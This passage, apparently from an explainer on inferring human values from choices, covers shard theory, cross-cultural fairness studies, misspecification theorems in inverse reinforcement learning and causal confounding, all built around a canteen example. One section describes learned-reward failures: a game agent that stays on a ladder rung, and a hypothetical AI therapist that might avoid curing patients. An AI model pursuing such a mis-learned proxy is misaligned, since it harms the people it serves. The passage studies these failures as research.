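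Some experiences change the brain enough to show on a scan. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire (2011) scanned 79 trainee taxi drivers in London, who spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. The trainees who went on to qualify started with brains much like those of the trainees who failed, but by the end they had gained grey matter in the back of the hippocampus, a region that supports spatial memory. The trainees who failed and a comparison group of non-drivers did not. This was not a randomised experiment, since the trainees who qualified had chosen to study harder, but the scans from before the training make an inborn difference in the hippocampus an unlikely explanation. The brain changes behind a taste for vegetables or a habit of sharing are probably much smaller.

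### Inborn rewards and learned concepts

Alignment researchers disagree about how far inborn signals determine what an adult values, but they share a rough picture of the brain. Evolutionarily old regions produce reward signals in response to things like food, warmth and pain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out with little knowledge and learns about the world from experience.

In a proposal he calls speculative, Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, argues that adult values are mostly concepts that people learn from language and culture. Once people are fed and safe, in his view, their inborn rewards give them little guidance, and they rely on ideas such as justice or success. People come to value these ideas through association, imitation of others and occasional reward. Millidge points out that people sometimes change their values after a conversation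 or a book, which would be odd if a fixed set of drives determined those values.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain's inborn drives, gives them more weight. A person who is neither hungry nor cold still wants status and the good opinion of her friends, and Byrnes regards those wants as no less basic than hunger. He thinks his own wish to act with integrity came from social drives and the situations he had been in, but says it now partly motivates him in its own right, even when he knows nobody would catch him. Millidge accepts that social approval is an inborn reward but doubts that it explains most behaviour directly. They disagree only about degree, but the difference affects whether a designer should look at a small set of drives that most people share or at the language and culture that each person has absorbed.

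Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, tries to explain how inborn reward signals form a person's values. In their example, a baby drinks some juice and the sugar triggers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the drink, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. Pope and Turner call this tendency a shard. As she grows up, she acquires many more shards, such as for approval, play and particular friends. Each one influences her most in situations like those that formed it. She ends up wanting juice and friends rather than the reward signal itself. Her values are all these shards together, and they may conflict.

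If shard theory is right, Ana may not have a single value for food. The smell of a stew like her mother's could activate one shard, and the sight of a colleague who is proud of eating no meat could activate another. The counter would then influence her choice partly by changing which of her values were active, so the designer could not simply subtract its influence as a distortion.

The childhood trials do not show which of these accounts is right. A child in Bonn may have become more generous because she wanted her mentor's approval, because she picked up an idea of what kind people do, or because she had often found sharing rewarding. The mentors provided all three influences at once. A trial in which some mentors praised sharing and others only practised it would be more informative.

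### What a perfect brain scan would leave out

Suppose a learner had a perfect scan of Ana's brain and could compute exactly how it works. It would no longer need her childhood to predict her next lunch, because whatever her childhood still contributes is already present in her brain and the rest of her body. But it would need everything that reaches her brain at that moment:

what she does next = f(her brain now, the inputs to it now)

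The inputs include the order of the dishes, the smell, the signals from an empty stomach and a remark from the person behind her. From the scan alone, the learner could work out that Ana would probably take whichever came first, the vegetable dish or the meat dish, but it could not predict which she would take today.

Predictions further ahead need more, because each input also changes the brain:

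her brain a moment later = g(her brain now, the inputs to it now)

To predict what Ana will eat at 40, the learner would have to apply the second rule repeatedly with ten years of inputs, including meals she has not eaten and people she has not met. It could invent those inputs and run a simulation, but Ana might end up with different tastes after a decade in a household that cooks vegetables than after a decade of business travel. The scan gives the designer no reason to plan for one outcome rather than the other.

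## How culture shapes choices and the data that learners use

Many of the influences on Ana's tastes over those ten years would come from other people, and members of the same group would influence her in similar ways. Culture means the values, norms and practices that a group shares and passes on. Its effect on choices is harder for a value learner to detect than the effect of a dish's position. A designer can move the dishes and see whether choices change, but if everyone in the data grew up with the same idea of a proper lunch, comparing their choices won't show how that idea affects what they choose.

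### How groups pass on values

People copy others selectively. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, describes tendencies to copy the majority, people who seem successful and people with prestige. Groups also have norms, rules about what members must or must not do, and enforce them with sanctions. In small hunter-gatherer communities, the sanctions start with gossip, a worse reputation and less help from others, and can end in exile or violence. Young children learn such rules quickly and protest when other children break them.

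Carruthers argues that people also internalise norms, meaning they come to value compliance for its own sake. On his account, believing that something is good makes people experience it as good. Wine tastes better to people who think it is expensive, and activity in the brain's reward regions changes too. In another experiment he cites, children acquired attitudes to two invented groups from hearing that one was good and the other bad, but not from seeing the groups paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. The experiments support the claim that beliefs can change what people value. It is a hypothesis that a single evolved mechanism does this for everything from food to morality, as Carruthers also claims.

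Suppose Ana never takes meat at the canteen on Fridays. Her lunches there don't show whether she has internalised a norm against it or only wants to avoid remarks from her colleagues. If she only wants to avoid remarks, the norm belongs to the steady push c, and she would order whatever she liked in a hospital where nobody knows her. If she has internalised the norm, it belongs to v, and a system that served her meat in the hospital would be ignoring something she values.

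Institutions such as markets and religions may also teach norms, by giving people daily practice in particular ways of dealing with others. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues looked for evidence of this in how people divide money.

### Dividing money in small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers part of a sum of money to another, the responder. The players are anonymous. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. A proposer who also cared only about money, and knew this, would offer the smallest amount possible. University students usually offer 40 to 50 per cent and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

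Almost all the early players of the ultimatum game were students. In 2001, *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reported results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, whose members played for one or two days' wages. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

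Responders varied just as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, though nearly half were for 30 per cent or less. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as low ones. In both groups, anyone who accepts a gift must repay it when the giver chooses, and a large gift puts the recipient in a subordinate position. A learner whose environment contained only sums of money would have to infer that the Au and Gnau players who refused high offers dislike getting more than half. To correct this, the designer would have to know about the custom already and add obligations to the environment's states.

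Two features of a society's economy, how much people gained from cooperating outside the family and how much they relied on markets, together accounted for 68 per cent of the variation between the societies' average offers. Age, sex and relative wealth did not predict individual offers. The fuller account, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005), reports that group membership explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers, so most of that variation is between people in the same society.

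Henrich and a partly new team ran a second round with 2,148 people in 15 populations, published as *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). They measured reliance on markets by the share of its calories that a household bought. In communities where this share was 20 percentage points higher, people offered 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the money. Christians and Muslims offered about 6 to 10 points more than other participants, although this did not hold on every measure.

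Both rounds show differences between societies, but neither shows that markets or religions cause fairness. Communities that already dealt fairly with strangers may have found it easier to trade, or contact with outsiders may have encouraged both fairness and trade.

The games are also evidence that cultures share some values. Minimum offers were not common in any of the societies, and even the lowest average offer was about a quarter of the money. Fear of refusal could explain some of this generosity, but three of the societies also played a version in which the recipient cannot refuse, and proposers still gave away 20, 31 and 32 per cent on average. A learner that assumed people everywhere care somewhat about fairness to strangers would probably have been right, but it could not have predicted how much they care.

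### Differences within and between countries

Henrich's teams picked societies that differed greatly, so their results are a poor guide to how much nationality reveals about an ordinary person. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90 per cent of the world's population. They measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness, using survey questions that had predicted people's choices in paid experiments. For patience, interviewers asked respondents to choose between an imaginary payment today and a larger one in 12 months, and adjusted the later amount over five questions to find the amount at which the respondent had no preference between the two.

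For each trait, about four-fifths of all pairs of countries had significantly different averages. But differences between countries account for only 7 per cent of the variation in readiness to punish and 13.5 per cent of the variation in patience, with the other traits in between. The rest is variation among people in the same country.

The widest regional gap in the survey is in patience, which averages 0.94 standard deviations higher in the United States, Canada and Australia than in South America. If patience follows a bell curve with the same spread in every country, a randomly chosen person from the more patient region would be less patient than a randomly chosen South American about one time in four.

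These percentages are only a rough measure of culture's influence. Random errors in people's answers inflate the variation within countries, which makes nationality look less important than it is. A country can also contain several cultures, and the differences between them count as variation within the country.

Some patterns held in nearly all countries. For example, patient people were more likely to save. This suggests that a trait such as patience affects behaviour similarly across cultures, even where its average level differs. The survey describes these differences and similarities but cannot show what caused them.

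### Rice farmers and wheat farmers

Paddy rice takes about twice as much labour as wheat and needs irrigation channels that neighbours share. According to one theory, this made rice-growing regions more collectivistic, meaning that people there give more weight to close relationships and the duties that come with them. Comparing rice-growing southern China with the wheat-growing north cannot show whether the theory is right, because the regions also differ in climate and history.

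*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) makes a better comparison, between two state farms 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in northern China. The Chinese government founded both in the 1950s on land that few people had farmed before. One lay low enough beside the Yellow River to irrigate rice. Most of the other was 50 to 100 metres above the river, so it grew wheat. The government sent ordinary citizens, army veterans and educated young people to both farms, apparently without matching their backgrounds to the crop. Of the 234 farmers in the study, only one was born in a province that mainly grows rice.

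When the farmers drew circles to represent themselves and their relatives, wheat farmers exaggerated the size of their own circle more than rice farmers did. They also imagined business deals with a friend and with a stranger, and said how much they would pay to reward honesty or punish a lie. Rice farmers favoured the friend by about $24 more than wheat farmers did, roughly half the gap between Singaporeans and Americans in an earlier study. The largest single difference was that rice farmers punished the dishonest stranger more harshly.

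Over a third of the participants from the rice farm had grown other crops that year because of water shortages. How much rice a farmer had recently planted did not affect the results, which suggests that the community's habits matter more than a person's own recent work. Nearly three-quarters of all participants had grown up on the farms.

Of these cross-cultural studies, this one gives the strongest evidence of causation, because near-random assignment makes differences in genes, climate or regional history unlikely explanations. But it compares only one farm of each kind, so the effects of any other difference between the two communities, such as an influential early leader, would look like effects of rice. The measured differences are also small, and the farmers volunteered for the study. A third result, that rice farmers more often grouped pictures by relationship (a rabbit with a carrot)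 than by category (a rabbit with a cat), appeared only after adjustment for age and other background differences.

### Teaching a machine a group's altruism

If values differ between groups, a learner could fit a separate reward function to each. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Culturally-attuned AI* with 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivistic, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic.

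The participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks, each in a separate kitchen, earn points for every onion soup they deliver within 60 seconds. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk further to get theirs. The participant could leave an onion for the other cook on a counter between the kitchens, but doing so took time away from making soup. The participants did not know that the other cook was a computer program. It signalled for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

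In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the groups overlapped heavily. The gap may not be due to culture, because the groups also differed in gender: 78 per cent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino participants. Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning were also related to sharing.

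The experiment did show that a helpful partner made participants share more. In the second round, participants moved to the less convenient kitchen, and the software randomly gave half of them a partner that shared its onions. Those participants shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. One minute with a helpful partner changed people's sharing by about as much as the difference between the two cultural groups.

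The researchers trained the learner on the first round only:

1. They cut the recordings into 2,958 sequences, each of which began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when the onion went into the participant's own pot or onto the shared counter. In 476 of them, the participant shared the onion.
2. They described each moment by 18 numbers, covering such things as the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion.
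3. For each group, they used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward function, in the form of a neural network, under which a simulated cook passed through much the same situations as the people had.

Both of the resulting reward functions placed a high value on onions in the cook's own pot. With that value set to 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino reward function and 0.08 in the White one.

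Oliveira and colleagues then applied both reward functions to six new kitchen layouts without further training, and the Latino one favoured sharing more in all six. The final test had no kitchen. At each step, an agent with a regular income decided whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The researchers replaced "onion" with "resource" by hand and kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The agent with 0.27 gave more often. Agents also tended to give more when they had plenty and the other had run out.

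The donation result follows almost directly from the two values, since an agent that gets more reward when others have money will give more away. It does not show that the Latino participants would have donated more than the White participants, and Oliveira and colleagues propose testing this on people. They also note that they studied only two groups and one kind of altruism, that players who shared lost points but no money, and that they designed the 18 numbers for this one game. They add that Maasai men play a trust game differently when it is presented as a local form of gift-giving. The values of 0.27 and 0.08 may therefore describe how these people behaved in one game more than how much they care about others.

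### Whose values language models express

Language models learn from text written in many cultures and from labellers' judgments. Early research found that the models' answers tended to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of different countries with human survey data on six cultural dimensions. The portrayals clustered near the middle of almost every scale and differed markedly from the human data.

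Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether such surveys measure a stable property of a model. They asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion-survey questions and compared the results with human answers from 15 countries. In some runs they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

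They also told the models to answer as people from a particular country would. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt they optimised with software reduced this ratio to about two, so people in another country were still a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate its people.

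Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues later also found unequal preferences when GPT-4o had to favour one country. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. The forced choice may have created a preference, or the neutral option may have hidden a weak one.

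Khan and colleagues compare the effect of format on models with the differences between countries. It would be more informative to compare it with how the same format changes affect people, because people's answers also depend on how a question is put, as the casino gamblers showed. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such surveys are worthless, but a developer who relies on one format could easily misjudge whose values a model expresses.

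### One reward function for everyone, or one for each group

Suppose half the customers at Ana's canteen come from the coast and half from the hills. The coastal customers take the vegetable dish 90 per cent of the time, and the hill customers take it 20 per cent of the time. A learner that does not distinguish them sees 55 per cent. With β = 1, the formula gives these values for R(vegetable) − R(meat):

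coast: ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20

hills: ln(20/80) ≈ −1.39

everyone together: ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20

The figure of 0.20 describes someone who hardly minds which dish she gets, and the canteen has no such customer. It still predicts how many vegetable dishes to cook, as long as nothing changes. But suppose the canteen adds a free dessert to the meat dish, worth 1 to every customer. Subtracting 1 from each difference and converting back to percentages gives:

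| | Vegetable dish before the dessert | Vegetable dish after the dessert |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal customers | 90% | 77% |
| Hill customers | 20% | 8% |
| Actual total | 55% | 43% |
| Total predicted by the single reward function | 55% | 31% |

The single reward function now gets even the total wrong. It models every customer as nearly indifferent, and therefore easily swayed by a dessert, but most of the real customers have a strong preference.

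Separate reward functions for the coast and the hills would predict the total correctly, but the designer has to decide how to divide people into groups. Nationality is easy to record, but it explains less than half of the variation that Falk and colleagues measured. Smaller groups also vary internally. Among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, Henrich and colleagues found average offers of 40 per cent in a big camp and 27 per cent in small ones.

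The learner could instead group people by how they behave, but the groups would depend on which behaviour it used. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by human survey scores on six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions. With only a few dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. At the canteen, a group of customers who seem to love vegetables might just be the people who eat early, when the vegetable dish is placed first.

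Statisticians often compromise by combining a person's own record with her group's average:

estimate = w × (value from her own record) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of values within the group, and s is the standard error of the estimate from her own record. As her record grows, s shrinks, w approaches 1 and the group matters less.

Suppose that τ is 1 in both groups, that their averages are 2.20 and −1.39, and that Ana has eaten at the canteen for only five days, choosing the vegetable dish on three of them. Her own record still gives 0.41, but s² is now 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83, so w is about 0.55. The estimate is 1.22 if the designer counts her as coastal and −0.41 if the designer counts her as a hill customer. After 100 lunches in the same proportion, the two estimates would be 0.48 and 0.33. In her first week, the system would therefore order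 vegetables for Ana if the designer had put her in the coastal group and meat if the designer had put her in the hill group. If she had one parent from each region, either grouping would be arbitrary.

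## How a wrong model of choice misleads the learner

If systematic influences such as a dish's position affect Ana's choices, the noisy-rationality formula is a misspecified model, meaning that its assumptions rule out the process that produced the data.

Collecting more data reduces random error but not the error caused by a wrong model of choice. Suppose again that Ana's real difference in value is 0.11 and that the counter adds a push of 0.3. After 100 lunches, the interval around the learner's estimate of 0.41 is wide enough to include the true value. After 10,000 lunches with her choices in the same proportion, the estimate is still 0.41, but the interval has narrowed to between 0.37 and 0.45 and excludes the true value.

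*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but noisy rationality has no term for that mistake. A learner that assumes noisy rationality could conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them, and it would become more confident with each missed deadline.

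### Options the person never considered

The formula divides each option's term by the total for all the options, so the learner needs to know what the options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the learner is wrong about the options. In their example, a shop sells a cheap, dull pack of peanuts and an expensive, flashy pack with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it.

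Suppose the learner starts by thinking it equally likely that she is thrifty or that she likes flashy packaging. A thrifty shopper values the cheap pack at 2 and the flashy one at 0, while a shopper who likes packaging has these values the other way round. With β = 1, and assuming she saw both packs, the formula gives

P(buys flashy, if thrifty) = exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(2)] ≈ 0.12

P(buys flashy, if she likes packaging) = exp(2) / [exp(0) + exp(2)] ≈ 0.88.

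One purchase of the flashy pack makes the learner 88 per cent sure that the shopper likes packaging, and five raise the odds to about 22,000 to 1. But if she never noticed the cheap pack, she would have bought the flashy one with probability 1 whatever her values were, so the five purchases provide no evidence either way.

Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person and a robot in small grid worlds with lava to avoid and a goal to reach. The robot inferred the person's values from the route she chose, but it had the wrong list of the routes she was choosing from. They measured regret, which is how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list. Median regret was zero for every type of error, but the averages varied widely:

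- When the robot's list contained all the person's routes and also a better one, average regret was 0.23.
- When the two lists only partly overlapped and the best route was on the robot's list alone, average regret was 2.06, and the highest was 24.7.

The largest losses occurred when the person took the least bad of several poor routes and that route was the worst on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer that she liked lava. Other errors cancelled out, so that average regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and the robot is equally likely to have either list.

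Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which will usually include something worse than what the person chose. This would not have helped with the peanuts, because the learner's list was already too long. It included a better pack, but the shopper bought the worse one because it was the only one she had noticed.

### How much error a model can tolerate

Even with the right options, the learner may be wrong about how values lead to choices. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors of this kind are harmless. Write f(R) for the policy that the learner expects from a person with reward function R, and g(R) for the policy that such a person really follows. The learner observes g(R) and looks for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under f. The model f is robust to g if

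f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f would lead to an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

Under the looser of Skalse and Abate's two standards of equivalence, two reward functions are equivalent if the same policies are best for both. Noisy rationality meets this standard exactly when people have some chance of taking every action and take the best actions most often. The pattern of their mistakes doesn't otherwise matter.

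A steady push breaks this condition because anyone with a weaker preference in the other direction will appear to prefer the option they are pushed towards. For example, with a push of 0.3 towards vegetables, a customer who values the meat dish 0.2 more would choose vegetables on about 52 days in 100.

The stricter standard requires both reward functions to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is unavailable. Under this standard, the noisy rationality model is robust only to a wrong β. A model in which people always choose the best action is not robust to any error under either standard.

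These standards treat a reward function that is almost right as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore replaced equivalence with a distance d. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they have little to do with each other. With similar side conditions, f is ε-robust to g if

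f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.

For noisy rationality, this holds exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)), where t changes the reward function by at most ε. In other words, people must behave as the formula would predict for someone with slightly different values.

A wrong β is still harmless, but other errors can do serious damage however small they are. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, a tiny difference between real and expected behaviour can lead the learner to a reward function that ranks policies in almost the reverse of the true order. Suppose Ana values the vegetable dish 0.01 more than the meat dish. The formula predicts that she will take it 50.25 per cent of the time, and 49.75 per cent if she values it 0.01 less. A shift of half a percentage point reverses the inferred order. This matters little if she hardly minds which dish she gets, but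 it could matter a lot if she has strong preferences and chooses erratically.

The discount rate γ causes a similar problem. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose an option gives a person a reward of 90 today and a reward of −100 tomorrow. If her γ is 0.90, the option is worth 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0, so she takes it as often as she leaves it. A learner given the correct reward for tomorrow but a γ of 0.91 would infer that today's reward is 91. At her real γ, the option would appear to be worth +1, and a system acting on that figure would choose it for her over a lunch worth 0.41. If both rewards were 100 times larger, she would behave in the same way and the error would be 100. Skalse and Abate proved that no error in γ is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of errors in the rule for how actions change states.

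All these theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that the results may improve if the designer can rule out some reward functions in advance, as long as the true one is not ruled out.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found a bad worst case but a more reassuring typical one. In the worst case, for actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they could always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. This example is contrived because the person has to be unusually fond of the exact actions in the data, such as turning the wheel by 12.37 degrees but not 12.36.

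The reassuring result assumes, roughly, that an action which becomes less likely as some reward rises does not become more likely again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under a precise version of this assumption,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/k) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and expected behaviour, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and k is a positive number that depends on how sharply behaviour responds to reward. For Ana, with a real difference of 0.11 and a push of 0.3, D is about 0.011 and k is about 0.22, so the squared error should be at most about 0.10, and it is 0.3², or 0.09. The theorem limits the error according to the size of the flaw in the model, but an error within that limit can still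 reverse the order of two dishes.

Hong and colleagues also derived an upper limit on D when the learner has the wrong discount rate. The limit rises with the largest possible reward, which fits the example with 90 and 100, but it is very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is 4.4, whereas mistaking a 60 per cent chance for 40 per cent gives a D of only 0.08.

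Their experiments were more encouraging than this limit. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then inferred the position of the landing pad using models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation. The error fell steadily as the model came closer to the players' behaviour. Simulated biases, such as short-sightedness, gave similar results. But the learner had to estimate only one number each time, which is much easier than estimating everything a person cares about.

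### Means mistaken for ends

A learner will probably often mistake a means for an end. Ana may take the vegetable dish because she enjoys it, or because she thinks it is good for her. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar choice between vegetables and ice cream. An assistant should cook more vegetables for someone who enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream for someone who eats vegetables only for her health.

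Reinforcement learning distinguishes between the reward of a state and its long-run value, which also counts the rewards it leads to. A learner that confuses the two infers a mixture:

inferred reward = (1 − b) × real reward + b × long-run value,

where b is greater than 0 and at most 1. It might seem that a small b would do little harm, since the system would still aim for states that lead somewhere good. Marklund and colleagues show that this is wrong with an example that has only three states:

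- The neutral state has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and leads to the preparation state.
- The preparation state is unpleasant and has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward, say 100, and leads straight back to the neutral state.

With these numbers, always moving on earns an average of 0.97 per step. If the learner sees people going through the preparation state and infers that it has a reward of 5, staying there appears to earn 5 per step and moving on only about 1. The system therefore stays in the preparation state forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any inferred reward above about 1 for that state would have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens for any fixed b, however small, if the goal is valuable enough and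 hard enough to reach.

They also showed how learning from comparisons can produce the error. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it. If people also consider where the clip leads, and each clip shows a single step, the method learns long-run value instead of reward, even with unlimited data. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

In an extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) cite an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A system that learned to value these short successes might repeat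 them forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in an unrewarding state on the way to them.

A possible remedy is to model why a person values something. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A standard learner might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, but it could not infer that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome as its own reward plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things she values. If Miriam values having flu at −10 and believes that the vaccine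 cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent, being vaccinated is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her. A learner with this model could also predict that she would value other ways of avoiding flu. However, it needs information about her beliefs as well as her actions, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open what it should do when her beliefs are false.

### Learning people's biases from data

A learner could try to learn how people choose instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, the process that turns her reward function into behaviour, including any biases. Because behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward function, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks, or that her planning is close to optimal.

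They tested the idea on 12 simulated agents in grid worlds. Some of these agents planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks. Half of them also chose with random noise. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward a system would earn if it acted on what the learner had inferred:

| How the learner modelled the agent | Average share of maximum reward |
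|---|---|
| Assumed it always plans perfectly | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned its planner, with rewards known in some tasks | 90% |
| Learned its planner, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned its planner, with neither assumption | 3% |

The learned planners did best on average, but only with one of the extra assumptions. The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For an agent that planned perfectly, an exact model of perfect planning earned 98 per cent, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87. The exact model also did better than that network for most of the biased agents when they chose without noise, but with noise its share fell as low as 9 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners need some combination of data and prior knowledge of human biases. They did not test the method on people, for whom nobody can check the inferred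 reward functions against the real ones.

### When better predictions do not reveal values

Larger data sets and language models have since made it possible to predict human choices in many kinds of task at once. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Its developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1, according to heise online's *Study*. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did.

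Most of the participants were educated people from industrialised Western countries, as Whalen notes in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. Marcel Binz, one of Centaur's developers, told Whalen that other researchers still need to validate the model. Psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, a critic of Centaur, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Accurate predictions in familiar experiments are therefore weak evidence that Centaur makes choices the way people do.

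Even a model that predicts choices better can be worse for inferring values. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove this with a small example, which also works as a canteen. Of nine customers, three prefer vegetables and six prefer meat. Two of the vegetable lovers take the vegetable dish and one takes soup. Four of the meat lovers take the meat dish and two take soup. The learner assumes that the two types are equally common, and can use either of two models:

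| | Share of vegetable lovers who take soup | Share of meat lovers who take soup |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Model B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model A matches the data exactly and makes the nine choices four times as probable as Model B does. But when a customer takes soup, Model A gives a one-half chance that she prefers meat, while Model B gives a two-thirds chance. Two of the three soup eaters prefer meat, so Model B infers preferences better. It succeeds because its error about soup happens to offset the learner's error about how common the two types of customer are. If the learner had the right proportions, Model A would do just as well.

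Milli and Dragan saw signs of the same problem in data from 60 people who moved through a grid world, some of whom were trying to teach a learner which tiles were safe. A model that accounted for teaching predicted the teachers' moves better than one that ignored it. But a learner that ignored teaching identified the safe tiles slightly more often, though this difference could have been due to chance.

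Centaur has a more basic limitation for value learning, because it predicts what a person will do but does not produce a reward function. A similar model could predict Ana's lunches very well wherever the vegetable dish stood, but the designer would still have to assume how a dish's position affects her choices before inferring which dish she prefers.

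## Why separating causes takes experiments

Before correcting for the effect of a dish's position on Ana, a designer needs to know whether position affects her at all. Ana took the vegetable dish on 80 per cent of the days when it stood first and on 40 per cent of the days when it stood last. At least two explanations fit this record:

- Position causes the choice, because Ana tends to take whatever she reaches first.
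- Hot weather causes both the position and the choice. Half the days are hot, and on those days the cook puts the vegetable dish first. Ana goes off heavy food in the heat, so she takes vegetables on 80 per cent of hot days and 40 per cent of cool days, wherever the dish stands.

The canteen staff could find out by tossing a coin each morning to decide which dish goes first. The coin toss does not depend on the weather, so about half the days would be hot whichever dish went first. If the weather explanation is right, Ana would then take vegetables on 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 per cent of days, whether they were first or second.

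| | If position causes the choice | If weather causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Cook decides, vegetable dish first | 80% | 80% |
| Cook decides, vegetable dish last | 40% | 40% |
| Coin decides, vegetable dish first | 80% | 60% |
| Coin decides, vegetable dish last | 40% | 60% |

A hundred days of coin tosses would almost certainly distinguish the two explanations. A result in between, such as 70 and 50 per cent, would mean that position and weather both matter.

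The cause of Ana's choice affects what a system should do for her. If position causes it, the gap of 1.8 between the two estimates of her taste comes from the layout of the counter. If the weather causes it, the gap probably reflects a real change in her appetite, and a system that orders her hospital meals should check the forecast.

### Seeing and doing

A causal graph is a diagram with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The first explanation has one arrow, from position to choice. The second has an arrow from weather to position and another from weather to choice. In the second graph, weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes position look like a cause of the choice.

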